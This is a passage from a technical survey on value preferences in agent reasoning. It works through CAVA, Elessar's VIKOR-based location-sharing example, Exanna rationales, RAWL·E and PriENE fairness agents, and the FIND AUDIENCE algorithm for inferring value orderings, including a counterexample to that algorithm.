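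The rule gives no answer when neither context is more specific. Suppose Frank's agent has one context for being with Harold, which puts privacy above pleasure, and another for being out after dark, which puts security above privacy. Both apply when Frank is out with Harold after dark. The two preferences are compatible, since they can form a single ordering of security, then privacy, then pleasure. But CAVA treats any two different perspectives on the same value as a conflict, and it cannot combine conflicting contexts unless one is more specific. McKinlay and colleagues note that some of these perspectives could be merged, but leave that for future work. Adding a third context for evenings with Harold does not fully solve the problem, because the original two still conflict and the agent would have to leave them out.

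An extended framework handles this better because it can include an argument for the preference that applies in each context. If two preferences conflict, people can argue about which should prevail, but the agent may have to wait for someone to make that argument.

### Is the extra modelling worth it?

A plain VAF needs three labels and one ordering for Frank's three arguments. A CAVA model with his three options and four features needs twelve outcomes, perspectives for the values, and a list of changes for every context. A designer could get any entry wrong, and even the sprinkler's four-entry outcome function contains a misprint. Values and norms also change, as Ajmeri and colleagues note, so the designer would have to keep revising the contexts.

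In return, people can see what to correct. If the sprinkler runs in the rain, its owner can check whether the controller has the wrong outcome, the wrong preference or no context for rain. With a plain VAF, the owner could only adjust the ordering of values, and a change that fixed the decisions on rainy days could lead to wrong ones on dry days.

It is not yet clear whether this helps in practice, because McKinlay and colleagues report no experiment and leave a software implementation to later work. Their model covers one agent's values, and they suggest combining it with norms to handle several agents. CAVA therefore cannot yet handle Frank's case, which involves two other people and two norms. Attacks on attacks look easier to start with, because a modeller can begin with a plain VAF and add an argument about preferences only when someone disputes one. CAVA's contexts make more sense for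 a device like the sprinkler, which repeatedly operates in the same few situations and can detect them with a sensor.

Both approaches make value inference harder. Three values have six strict rankings, but if the ranking can differ across four contexts, an observer must consider 1,296 combinations. The observer also needs to know the context. Someone who saw that the sprinkler was off and did not know about the rain would conclude that its owner cares more about saving water than about the garden.

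## How do Ajmeri and colleagues use value preferences in agents that follow norms?

Ajmeri and colleagues also tie value preferences to contexts, but their agents choose actions by arithmetic instead of by comparing arguments. This line of work began in 2017 with *Arnor*, in which Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues gave developers a method for building personal agents that respect privacy. The developer models the norms around the user and how the agent's actions affect people's social experience.

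*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) lets an agent that breaks a norm share selected parts of its context with others. For example, a phone that rings aloud in a library could reveal that the call is urgent. In simulations, such agents learned norms better with fewer sanctions and better satisfied their own goals. But they still aimed only at the best experience for their own users. In 2020, Elessar added the values of everyone else an action affects.

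### How an Elessar agent chooses an action

An Elessar agent stores preferences such as (pleasure ≻ privacy, olympiad), which give only the order of two values. To combine the preferences of several people, it needs numbers. Ajmeri and colleagues obtain these by cardinal voting, in which people give ratings on a fixed scale. The agent uses two kinds of number:

- The utility *f*<sub>*v*</sub>(*a*) measures how far action *a* promotes value *v* in the current context.
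- The weight *w*<sub>*v*</sub> measures how much a person cares about that value.

Norms affect the decision through the utilities, which the agent sets according to how well an action complies with the norms in force and which sanctions it might attract. An agent can therefore break a norm if the benefit is large enough. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* describes a stricter design, in which an agent first rules out every action that its norms forbid and then picks the most valuable of the rest. Under that design, the agent would rule out a post that Harold has prohibited, however much pleasure it would give Frank.

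The Elessar agent then applies VIKOR, an existing method for choosing between options by several criteria at once. Each value of each person is one criterion, so four values and two people give eight. For each criterion, the agent finds the highest and lowest utility that any available action offers, *f*<sub>*v*,max</sub> and *f*<sub>*v*,min</sub>. The weighted shortfall of an action is

*d*<sub>*v*</sub>(*a*) = *w*<sub>*v*</sub> × (*f*<sub>*v*,max</sub> − *f*<sub>*v*</sub>(*a*)) / (*f*<sub>*v*,max</sub> − *f*<sub>*v*,min</sub>).

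The best action for a value has a shortfall of 0, and the worst has a shortfall equal to the full weight. If every action has the same utility, the shortfall is 0 for all of them. The agent then gives each action three scores, for which lower is better:

- The total shortfall is *S*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *d*<sub>*v*</sub>(*a*).
- The worst single shortfall is *R*(*a*) = max<sub>*v*</sub> *d*<sub>*v*</sub>(*a*).
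- The combined score is *Q*(*a*) = *k* × (*S*(*a*) − *S*<sub>min</sub>) / (*S*<sub>max</sub> − *S*<sub>min</sub>) + (1 − *k*) × (*R*(*a*) − *R*<sub>min</sub>) / (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>min</sub>).

The number *k*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the total matters compared with the worst single shortfall. The agent takes the action with the lowest *Q* if the next lowest *Q* is higher by at least a threshold *h*, or if the action also has the lowest *S* and *R*. Otherwise, the agent may take any action whose *Q* is within *h* of the lowest. The threshold reflects the user's attitude to risk.

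### The calculation for Times Square

In Times Square, Frank's app can share his location with everyone, with the friends he and Harold have in common, or with Grace only. Frank gives pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 each, and privacy and security a weight of 1 each. Harold gives privacy a weight of 4 and his other three values a weight of 1 each. Four of the eight criteria have the same utility under every option, so they add nothing to the scores. The table shows the weighted shortfalls for the other four, and the scores for *k* = 0.5.

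| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | *S* | *R* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The message to Grace has the lowest *Q*, so the agent shares only with her. A public post has a slightly lower total shortfall, but nearly all of it falls on Harold's privacy.

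For other values of *k*, the combined scores are 1 − *k* for everyone, 1 for common friends and *k*/3 for Grace. The message to Grace ranks first when *k* is below 0.75, and the public post ranks first above that. The threshold *h*, which the example does not specify, also matters because the message does not have the lowest *S*. When *k* is 0.5, the scores of the message and the public post differ by 0.33, so with a larger threshold the agent could choose the public post instead.

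Frank's security has a utility of 0 when only Grace knows where he is and 1 when his friends do, which seems odd because his promise to Grace is presumably meant to keep him safe. If the message to Grace also scored 1 for security, the three totals would be 5, 6 and 4, and that message would have the lowest score on every measure, whatever the values of *k* and *h*.

### Fair to values or fair to people?

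Ajmeri and colleagues take their idea of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, whose maximin principle favours the arrangement under which the worst-off person does best. The score *R* is supposed to serve this principle, but it picks out the largest shortfall on a single value rather than adding up everything that one person loses.

This makes a difference in Times Square. The next table gives each person's total shortfall and their weighted utility, which is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by its weight.

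| Share with | Frank's shortfall | Harold's shortfall | Frank's weighted utility | Harold's weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

If *R* measured the largest shortfall of any one person, its values would be 4, 4 and 5, and the public post would have both the lowest *S* and the lowest *R*. Weighted utility gives a similar answer. The worst-off person has 1.5 under either wider option but only 0.5 under the message to Grace, because Frank gives up so much. Applying maximin strictly to people would therefore expose Harold.

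The message has the highest combined utility, at 8, compared with 6.5 for the public post and 5 for common friends. Ajmeri and colleagues describe minimising *S* as maximising the society's total utility, but the message ranks second on *S*. The two rankings can differ because VIKOR rescales every criterion to the same range before applying the weights.

Most people would probably still choose the message to Grace because Harold has forbidden the public post, a reason that has little to do with who is worse off overall. In Elessar, a prohibition can only lower some of the utilities, so the agent has no separate way to give Harold's refusal special importance.

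All these comparisons also assume that a given rating means the same thing for Frank and Harold. Harold's weights add up to 7 and Frank's to 6, and the method doesn't require equal totals, so a user could gain influence by giving higher numbers. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge more generally that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and suggest sanctions and guilt as possible remedies.

### The 2020 simulation

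To test Elessar, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men, about their attitudes to privacy. The students then chose who should see their location in eight situations, such as studying in a library, hiking at night and visiting a drug rehabilitation centre. In a second round, they learned which values they would promote or demote by sharing their location or not, and chose again.

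The researchers turned the answers into tables of utilities. One student, for example, wanted nobody to know about attending a conference with co-workers. That student's privacy utility is 1 if the app shares with nobody and 0.5 if it shares with companions. The simulated society had 580 agents, each with the preferences of one student, which moved between the eight places. Ajmeri and colleagues ran it three times for 2,000 steps and compared Elessar with three simpler strategies:

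- **Primary user** considers only the preferences of the person whose phone it is.
- **Conservative** picks the most restrictive policy among those that the users' preferences favour.
- **Majority** picks the most common policy.

| Strategy | Mean experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Conservative | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
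| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Experience is a person's weighted utility in an interaction. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst experiences that users accumulate over a period. Elessar's mean experience is only about 2% higher than majority voting's, but its worst outcome is half as bad as the nearest competitor's. On average, the method protects the worst-off person better than one would expect from the Times Square example.

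Ajmeri and colleagues also simulated societies in which most people were cautious, conscientious or casual about privacy. Elessar had the best worst-case experience and the highest fairness in all three. In the casual society, majority voting had a slightly higher mean, at 1.387 to Elessar's 1.383. (The paper's discussion attributes a result of this kind to the cautious society, but its table shows Elessar ahead there.)

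The majority strategy is a weaker baseline than Ajmeri and colleagues suggest. They say it corresponds to maximising utility, but Elessar has a higher mean in three of the four societies, which would be impossible if the majority strategy maximised utility in each interaction. The simulated agents also use the same preset utilities that the researchers use to judge them. The results therefore show that the calculation works when its inputs are correct, but not whether a real agent could obtain such inputs. The experiment also did not vary the norms or sanctions.

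### Orderings compared with weights

Elessar shares with value-based argumentation the idea that actions promote and demote values, and that people differ in how much each value matters to them. However, it uses no argumentation framework, so it has no arguments, attacks or defeats. People supply the ratings, so it does not infer preferences from behaviour.

The numbers can change the decision even if the ranking of values stays the same, as also happens when Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues add up the values behind norms. In the next table, Harold always ranks privacy first, and only the weight of privacy changes. Frank's numbers stay the same, and *k* is 0.5.

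| Harold's weight for privacy | *S* (everyone, friends, Grace) | *R* (everyone, friends, Grace) | Lowest *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2, 3.5, 5 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | everyone |
| 3 | 3.5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 2 | tie between everyone and Grace |
| 4 | 4.5, 6, 5 | 4, 4, 2 | Grace |
| 5 | 5.5, 7, 5 | 5, 5, 2 | Grace |

Harold's ordering alone is not enough to predict what the agent would do. The weights add useful information if Harold really cares four times as much about privacy as about security, but few people could say whether their own ratio is 3 or 4. Ranking two values is easier, and a decision based on a ranking cannot depend on a falsely precise number.

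Weights can reproduce a strict ordering. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a full loss on the first value outweighs full losses on both of the others. This stops working when losses are partial, since a quarter loss on the first value counts for less than half losses on both of the others. A decision-maker who refuses to trade any privacy for any amount of pleasure needs a strict ordering or a fixed limit.

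The strongest argument for numbers is that they can represent degrees. In van der Weide and colleagues' housing example, a buyer who ranks cost above a central location must choose a suburban house even if it is only $1 cheaper. Weights should prevent this, but the problem recurs in VIKOR when there are only two houses. The $1 is then the entire price range, so the more expensive house receives the full weight for cost as its shortfall. The buyer can avoid this only by giving both prices the same rating.

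Because of this rescaling, a rejected option can also affect the agent's choice among the others. Suppose Frank and Harold have no friends in common, so the agent can share only with everyone or with Grace. The totals become 4 and 5, and at *k* = 0.5 both options have a *Q* of 0.50. Losing its worst option has left the agent with no reason to prefer Grace. In contrast, under Black and Atkinson's rules for arguments about actions, removing an action the agent would not choose never changes the decision.

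Numerical preferences have a clearer advantage over orderings when several people are involved. A VAF has no rule for what to do when Frank's and Harold's orderings lead to different decisions. Elessar always has a rule, though the result depends on *k* and on the ratings being comparable. Ajmeri and colleagues contrast Elessar with the 2018 version of Jiminy, which looks for a decision that the stakeholders agree on. They point out that such a decision is not necessarily fair to all of them.

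Argumentation explains decisions better than scores do. Frank's agent can tell Harold that *Q* was 0.17 for one option and 0.50 for another, but Harold cannot dispute a score without knowing which of the utilities or weights behind it is wrong. An argument identifies the fact or value preference he would have to challenge.

Murukannaiah and colleagues, who include three of Elessar's four authors, want a language in which people can state value preferences either as an order or as numbers. They warn that these preferences are not in general the expected utilities of game theory. They also write that asking people directly which values they prefer is "likely to be futile", because answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict what people do. That criticism applies to Elessar's survey, although its questions about sharing a location were more realistic than trolley problems.

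An earlier poster by the group on a related framework, *Ethics Values and Personal Agents*, lists an alternative as future work, namely learning users' value preferences by machine learning. Liscio, Murukannaiah and colleagues later worked on this problem, calling it value inference.

### Exanna: choosing which reasons to give

Exanna lets an agent justify its actions to others. Tzeng developed it in a 2023 dissertation, *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence*, alongside agents that respond to emotions, hints and messages as well as sanctions. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh describe its method and test it in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024).

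In their example, Bella does not wear a mask at the office because there is no risk of infection and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella tells her only that there is no risk and keeps her eczema private.

An Exanna agent stores value preferences as weights that add up to 1 in each context. For example, it might give health 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and the reverse in normal times. It multiplies the payoff for each value by its weight, adds the results, and takes account of the sanctions it expects. When another agent is watching, they proceed as follows:

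1. The acting agent finds the rules that support its action, such as "no mask if there is no risk and the other person is a colleague". It has learned these rules from earlier rewards.
2. It removes any private fact that relates neither to its own values nor to the observer's.
3. It sends the remaining facts to the observer as its rationale.
4. The observer adds these facts to its beliefs and works out what it would do in the same situation.
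5. The observer accepts the rationale if its own choice matches the action, and responds with a positive or negative sanction.

Tzeng and colleagues simulated 200 agents that met in homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. Half valued only health and half valued only freedom, defined as following their own preference about masks. The researchers compared Exanna with agents that share all their information and agents that share their complete rules. They ran each society ten times for 30,000 steps.

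| | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff (from −3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept | none | almost none | 25% |
| Deviation from own goal (from 0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The gain in privacy is large but unsurprising, since only Exanna agents withhold anything, and the gain in acceptance is small. The improvement in payoff seems to come partly from agents giving way after others rejected their rationales. Freedom-loving agents received slightly lower payoffs from their own actions than they did in the other societies (0.94 instead of 0.96), while agents of both types received higher payoffs as observers. More mask-wearing would explain these payoffs at least as well as more persuasive reasons for not wearing masks.

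An agent that gives one value a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0 never has to trade them off, so we can learn little from these runs about mixed motives. Tzeng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Exanna again had the highest payoff, at 0.65 compared with 0.53 and 0.52. It also had the highest acceptance rate, at 63%, but the difference from sharing everything (61%) was not statistically significant. In all the runs, agents knew which value each observer cared about, which a real agent would have to find out.

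Exanna comes closer to argumentation than Elessar. Like an argument, a rationale has premises and a conclusion, and choosing it to suit the observer follows Perelman's idea that an argument's strength depends on its audience. But the observer can only accept or reject the rationale. Alice cannot reply that a colleague tested positive that morning. In a VAF, that reply would be an attack from a factual argument.

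Tzeng and colleagues mention other researchers' agents that settle privacy conflicts by exchanging arguments, and say that Exanna instead aims to explain decisions. Exanna's rationales are imperfect evidence of the speaker's own values. For example, Bella's explanation suggests that she cares about health, but leaves out how much she dislikes masks.

### RAWL·E: fairness without value preferences

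Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) move away from value preferences in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*. They object that preferences and existing behaviour show only what people want and do, which may be unjust. An agent that learns norms from them could perpetuate a system in which some members exploit others. Their RAWL·E agents follow the maximin principle directly.

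The agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. After every action, a RAWL·E agent compares the well-being of the worst-off agent before and after. It adds 0.4 to its own reward if this minimum has risen, subtracts 0.4 if it has fallen, and adds nothing if it is unchanged. Woodgate and colleagues call this a self-directed sanction. (In describing the experiment, they instead apply the penalty when an agent could have raised the minimum and did not.)

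Each agent records what it does as if-then rules, and a rule becomes a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it. Under one norm that emerged, an agent in good health with a medium supply of berries throws one to a neighbour whose well-being is low. A norm here is therefore a widespread habit, whereas Elessar's norms are commitments and prohibitions that one person owes to another.

In the experiments, four agents gather, eat and throw berries on a grid. In the "capabilities" version, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment" version, each agent has its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. Well-being is the number of days an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. The comparison agents use the same learning method without maximin. The results in the table come from the paper's longer version,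 *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), and are averages over 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| | Capabilities: comparison | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotment: comparison | Allotment: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is equal) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
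| Length of episode | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

RAWL·E agents shared well-being more equally without lowering the total. In the allotment version, they also used cooperative norms more often, about 42 times compared with 26. The benefit was less clear for berries eaten. The worst-off agent in the allotments ate 4.50 berries instead of 3.79, which was not a significant difference, and the gain in survival time was negligible.

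The reward design makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to maximin. Woodgate and colleagues cut RAWL·E agents' reward for finding or eating a berry from 1.0 to 0.8 so that these agents would not simply receive more reward. They left the reward for throwing a berry at 0.5 for both kinds of agent, which makes throwing relatively more attractive to a RAWL·E agent even before the maximin sanction applies. A third society with the reduced rewards but no maximin would have separated the two effects.

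### Combining several principles

A single principle can give unwelcome results, and Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, respond by combining several. Their PriENE agents pursue their own reward and add the average of three self-directed sanctions. These come from maximin, utilitarianism (raise total well-being) and egalitarianism (reduce differences). Woodgate and Ajmeri report preliminary results for berries accumulated over 1,000 episodes:

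| Society | Inequality | Lowest share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 |

PriENE ranks first or second on every measure shown. Agents that followed maximin alone barely raised the lowest share above that of self-interested agents, but they had the highest total, which is the utilitarian goal. An agent that learns to pursue a principle therefore does not necessarily achieve that principle's goal. The abstract reports no significance tests, so small differences, such as that between 0.37 and 0.38, may be due to chance.

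Averaging the sanctions lets one principle outweigh another, as values can in Elessar. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention a stricter alternative, in which a negative result from any one principle makes the whole sanction negative.

Building principles into an agent leaves open whose values count, because the designer has to choose the principles. Woodgate (2025) accepts in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent with a single moral doctrine may impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Future work in the same programme is to take stakeholders' beliefs and preferences into account and to study which principles suit which contexts.

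### Changing norms and values together

Elessar takes both norms and value preferences as given. The 2026 agenda on value-norm equilibrium by Ajmeri and colleagues asks how a whole sociotechnical system can adjust them to each other. A system is in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values, so that people can comply with the norms and act on their values at the same time. Near-equilibrium can be enough, and some disobedience may even be desirable. The agenda distinguishes several kinds of misalignment:

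| What fails to match | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious objections |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone goes without a mask in a pandemic |
| A person's values and a norm | A vaccination mandate applies to someone who objects |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works among people without masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination rule outlives the pandemic |
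| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

If most passengers ignore a rule, the organisation may need to change it, but the lung patient could be in the right even though the majority disagrees. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want to measure misalignment for individuals and groups as well as the whole system, and to track how it changes over time. A pattern of violations and complaints is better evidence of misalignment than one broken rule, which may be noise. They also suggest that people could deliberately break a norm in low-risk ways and explain why, to show the organisation where the norm fits badly.

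The organisation can then reduce the misalignment through norm revision, by changing a norm's conditions, sanctions or priority. Members can also reduce it through value reflection, in which they reconsider which values come first or how strongly to prefer them, or become aware of a preference that had been implicit. The agenda thus treats a value preference as having both an order and a strength. Either process could begin at a tipping point, for example when members lose confidence that the organisation can protect their security and they stop following its norms. People may also follow a successful norm for so long that it changes what they value.

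People lose trust in norms that change too slowly and cannot coordinate when norms change too fast. Organisations that always adapted to their members might respond to passing demands, but if members never reconsidered their values, the norms would have to become more rigid or complex.

Value reflection is the more delicate of the two because Ajmeri and colleagues include "influencing the values" of members as one way to reach equilibrium. An employer could use the same methods to make staff accept a bad rule. Ajmeri and colleagues want agents to consult their principals when necessary so that people stay involved, and they want reflection to preserve autonomy and a variety of values. They do not explain how a system would distinguish helping people reflect on their values from pressuring them to change those values.

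Argumentation has a small role in this plan. Once an organisation has a list of possible changes to a norm, Ajmeri and colleagues propose using argumentation and computational social choice, the study of methods such as voting, to combine members' differing preferences and choose a change. They want the procedure to be fair, transparent and hard to manipulate.

The agenda leaves out two further uses of existing argumentation methods. Bench-Capon and Modgil's arguments about why a society adopts a norm are directly relevant to when it should revise that norm. Modgil and Bench-Capon's arguments about value orderings would let a member record reasons for changing a preference, which is close to what value reflection requires.

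It also contains no experiment or working system. According to Smith's *Congratulations to the AAMAS2026 best paper award winners* (2026), it was nominated for the conference's Blue Sky Ideas Award. Any system of this kind would need a current record of its members' value preferences, and a one-time survey would soon be out of date. Under the agenda, each agent would learn its principal's values from their continuing interactions.

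## Which orderings of values fit the arguments an agent accepts?

A VAF turns a value ordering into a set of accepted arguments. Value inference requires the reverse, because an observer may know which arguments Frank accepts but not how he ranks the values behind them. In 2004, Dunne and Bench-Capon published an algorithm for this problem called FIND AUDIENCE ("audience" is the literature's term for a value ordering). They designed it for people in a dispute who know which arguments they want to accept but are unsure of their own value preferences. An observer can apply it to the arguments Frank accepts.

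### Why a full set is easier to explain than one argument

Finding an ordering under which an agent accepts one particular argument is NP-complete. The FIND AUDIENCE algorithm instead takes all the arguments the agent accepts as input, and its running time grows only with the square of the number of arguments.

The difference lies in how much the observer has to guess. Suppose the observer knows only that Frank accepts A, the pleasure argument for posting. Either he ranks pleasure above privacy, so that B's attack on A fails, or C defeats B. In a larger diagram C would have attackers of its own, those attackers would have attackers too, and the possibilities would multiply. An observer who knows the full set has nothing to guess. Under a strict ranking, the set fits exactly when:

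- every attack between two accepted arguments fails
- for every rejected argument, some accepted argument defeats it

An observer also learns less from a single accepted argument. Dunne and Bench-Capon call a pair of values critical for an argument if the agent can accept the argument when the first value ranks higher, but never when the second does. Privacy and security form a critical pair for B, since Frank accepts B only if he ranks privacy above security. A has no critical pair, because Frank accepts it under four of the six orderings, and those four include both rankings of every pair of values. His accepting A shows only that he does not put privacy first. Finding critical pairs is even harder in general, because the observer must find one ordering under which the agent can accept the argument and also rule out every ordering that ranks the two values the other way round.

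### FIND AUDIENCE on Frank's arguments

The algorithm builds a list of value preferences:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. For every attack between two accepted arguments, record that the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's. Report failure if the two values are the same.
3. Add every preference that follows from those on the list. For example, pleasure over privacy and privacy over security give pleasure over security.
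4. Report failure if the list now contains a cycle.
5. For each rejected argument, look for an accepted argument that attacks it, and report failure if there is none.
   - (a) If some accepted argument has the same value as the rejected one, check that no preference on the list makes the attack fail.
   - (b) Otherwise, record that the attacker's value ranks above the rejected argument's value.
6. Return any ordering that agrees with the list.

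In Frank's original diagram, B (privacy) attacks A (pleasure), and C (security) attacks B. The table again uses S for security, P for privacy and L for pleasure.

| Accepted arguments | What the algorithm finds | Orderings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | C must defeat B, so S ≻ P | S ≻ P ≻ L, S ≻ L ≻ P, L ≻ S ≻ P |
| {B, C} | C's attack must fail, so P ≻ S; B must defeat A, so P ≻ L | P ≻ S ≻ L, P ≻ L ≻ S |
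| {A, B, C} | both attacks must fail, so L ≻ P and P ≻ S | L ≻ P ≻ S |
| {C} | no accepted argument attacks A, so failure | none |

The set {A, C} does not determine where pleasure ranks, whereas {A, B, C} determines the whole ordering, although it contains arguments both for and against posting. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, say that an agent in this position should act only on accepted arguments whose attacks on other arguments all succeed. B's attack on A fails, so Frank posts.

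No ordering fits {C} because Frank never accepts C alone, although he accepts it under every ordering. If C defeats B, nothing stops him from accepting A, and if C's attack on B fails, he accepts B. Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore warn that failing to find an ordering for a set does not count against the individual arguments in it. It may only mean that the observer missed another argument the agent accepts.

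The four remaining sets leave out C, which nothing attacks, so they fail too. Only three of the eight possible sets fit any ordering, so Frank's answers could show that the model is wrong.

FIND AUDIENCE also exposes a slip in the paper that introduced it. Dunne and Bench-Capon illustrate VAFs with a shorter version of the case of Hal, the diabetic who takes Carla's insulin. It has four arguments, and the attacks form a ring:

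| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hal may endanger Carla by taking her insulin. | life | 4 |
| 2. Hal will die without it, and the threat to Carla is only potential. | life | 1 |
| 3. The insulin is Carla's property. | property | 2 |
| 4. Hal can replace it after the emergency. | property | 3 |

According to the paper, an agent accepts arguments 2 and 3 if it puts life first, and 2 and 4 if it puts property first. But FIND AUDIENCE reports failure for {2, 3}, because neither argument attacks argument 4. Working through the attacks also shows that the agent accepts 2 and 4 under both orderings, so one cannot tell from its accepted arguments how it ranks life and property.

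### The gap in step 5a

As printed, step 5a checks a pair of values but does not record it. This can make the algorithm return a wrong ordering. Take three arguments:

- *x* and *z* promote value *v*₁.
- *y* promotes value *v*₂.
- *y* attacks *z*, and there are no other attacks.

Suppose the agent accepts *x* and *y* but rejects *z*. The only possible reason is that *y* defeats *z*, which requires *v*₂ to rank above *v*₁. Step 2 adds no preference to the list, because *x* and *y* do not attack each other. Step 5a applies because *x* has the same value as *z*, but it also adds nothing, since *y* attacks *z* and no preference on the list makes that attack fail. The list is still empty at the end, so the algorithm may return *v*₁ ≻ *v*₂. Under that ordering, the attack fails and the agent accepts all three arguments.

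Bench-Capon and colleagues kept step 5a unchanged in 2007 but made a stronger claim about it. Their version returns the list itself, and they state as a theorem that every strict ranking that agrees with the list produces the accepted set, but the three arguments above are a counterexample.

Recording the pair in step 5a does not fully fix the program, because a rejected argument can have several accepted attackers and the program might pick the wrong one. Suppose an agent accepts three arguments, one each for the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, and rejects two others. The first rejected argument promotes *v*₁, and the accepted arguments for *v*₂ and *v*₃ both attack it. The second promotes *v*₂, and only the accepted argument for *v*₁ attacks it. If the program first records *v*₂ ≻ *v*₁, it then also needs *v*₁ ≻ *v*₂ and reports failure, although the ordering *v*₃ ≻ *v*₁ ≻ *v*₂ fits.

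A safer method builds the ordering from the top. At each step, the program may place a value next if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever an accepted argument for this value attacks another accepted argument, the attacked argument's value is already in place.
- Every rejected argument for this value has an accepted attacker whose value is the same or already in place.

If values remain and none meets both conditions, no ordering fits. Choosing one eligible value over another cannot make the method fail, because placing one value never makes it harder to place another. If a fitting ordering exists, its highest unplaced value always meets the conditions. The program checks the attacks at most once for each place in the ranking, so it remains fast.

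When several values qualify, each choice leads to a different ordering, and together the choices give all the orderings that fit. For {A, C}, the program can start with security or pleasure, but it can choose privacy only after security. This gives the three orderings in the table.

The 2007 paper also adapts FIND AUDIENCE to sets that are merely admissible, which would help an observer who has seen only some of the accepted arguments. The adapted version is too strict because it requires an accepted argument to attack every outside attacker, even though an outside attack can fail without a counterattack. For example, it reports failure for {B}, although B needs no defence against C if Frank ranks privacy above security. Building the ordering from the top also solves this problem, if the program may place an outside attacker's value once it has placed the value of the argument under attack.

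### How much the accepted arguments leave open

Frank's diagram works better if A and B attack each other, since he cannot both post and not post. From the accepted set {A, C}, an observer then learns only that Frank does not rank privacy first, because either A or C could defeat B. Four orderings fit instead of three. FIND AUDIENCE would record only one of the two explanations and miss an ordering, whereas building the orderings from the top value down finds all four.

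Choices between incompatible actions generally reveal little about lower-ranked values. If ten arguments for ten different values all attack one another, the agent accepts only the argument for its highest-ranked value. The other nine values could be in any order, which leaves 362,880 possible rankings.

An observer learns more by asking which attacks a person regards as defeats. In the original diagram, Frank might accept A and C and add that B would defeat A without C. His answer implies that he ranks security over privacy and privacy over pleasure, so only one ordering fits. If he says instead that B's attack on A fails, two orderings fit.

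Knowing every defeat may not be enough to determine the ordering. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, prove that a diagram guarantees a unique strict ranking only if, for every two values, an argument for one attacks an argument for the other. Frank's diagram fails this condition because it has no attack between a pleasure argument and a security argument. With Schwartz's ten values, a modeller would need at least 45 attacks, one for each pair. A designer who wants to learn a user's ordering could use this result to choose which arguments to ask about.

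Other researchers infer preferences between arguments rather than between values. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) presents an algorithm that lists the sets of preferences under which an agent would accept a given set of arguments. The number of such sets can grow exponentially, so *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation* (2026) addresses only whether any preferences would produce a given result. Preferences between arguments are less useful for an agent that has to act in new situations. Knowing that Frank prefers C to B does not help an observer predict how he will judge the next privacy argument, unless the observer assumes that he was comparing the values behind B and C. The 2024 paper leaves an extension to VAFs for future work.

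### Can one diagram explain several people?

*Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues, 2016) starts from people's reports of which arguments defeat which. A group's reports are rationalisable if one shared set of attacks, one shared assignment of values to the arguments, and a value ordering for each person would together produce them. An ordering may contain ties and leave some values uncompared, and an attack between arguments whose values are tied or uncompared still succeeds.

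For a single person, with attacks and labels known, the reports are rationalisable exactly when they meet three conditions:

1. Every reported defeat is an attack in the diagram. Preferences can cancel attacks but cannot create them.
2. The cancelled attacks do not require a cycle of preferences. Each one requires the attacked argument's value to rank above the attacker's, so a person can never cancel an attack between two arguments for the same value.
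3. The preferences required by the cancelled attacks do not also cancel an attack that the person reports as a defeat.

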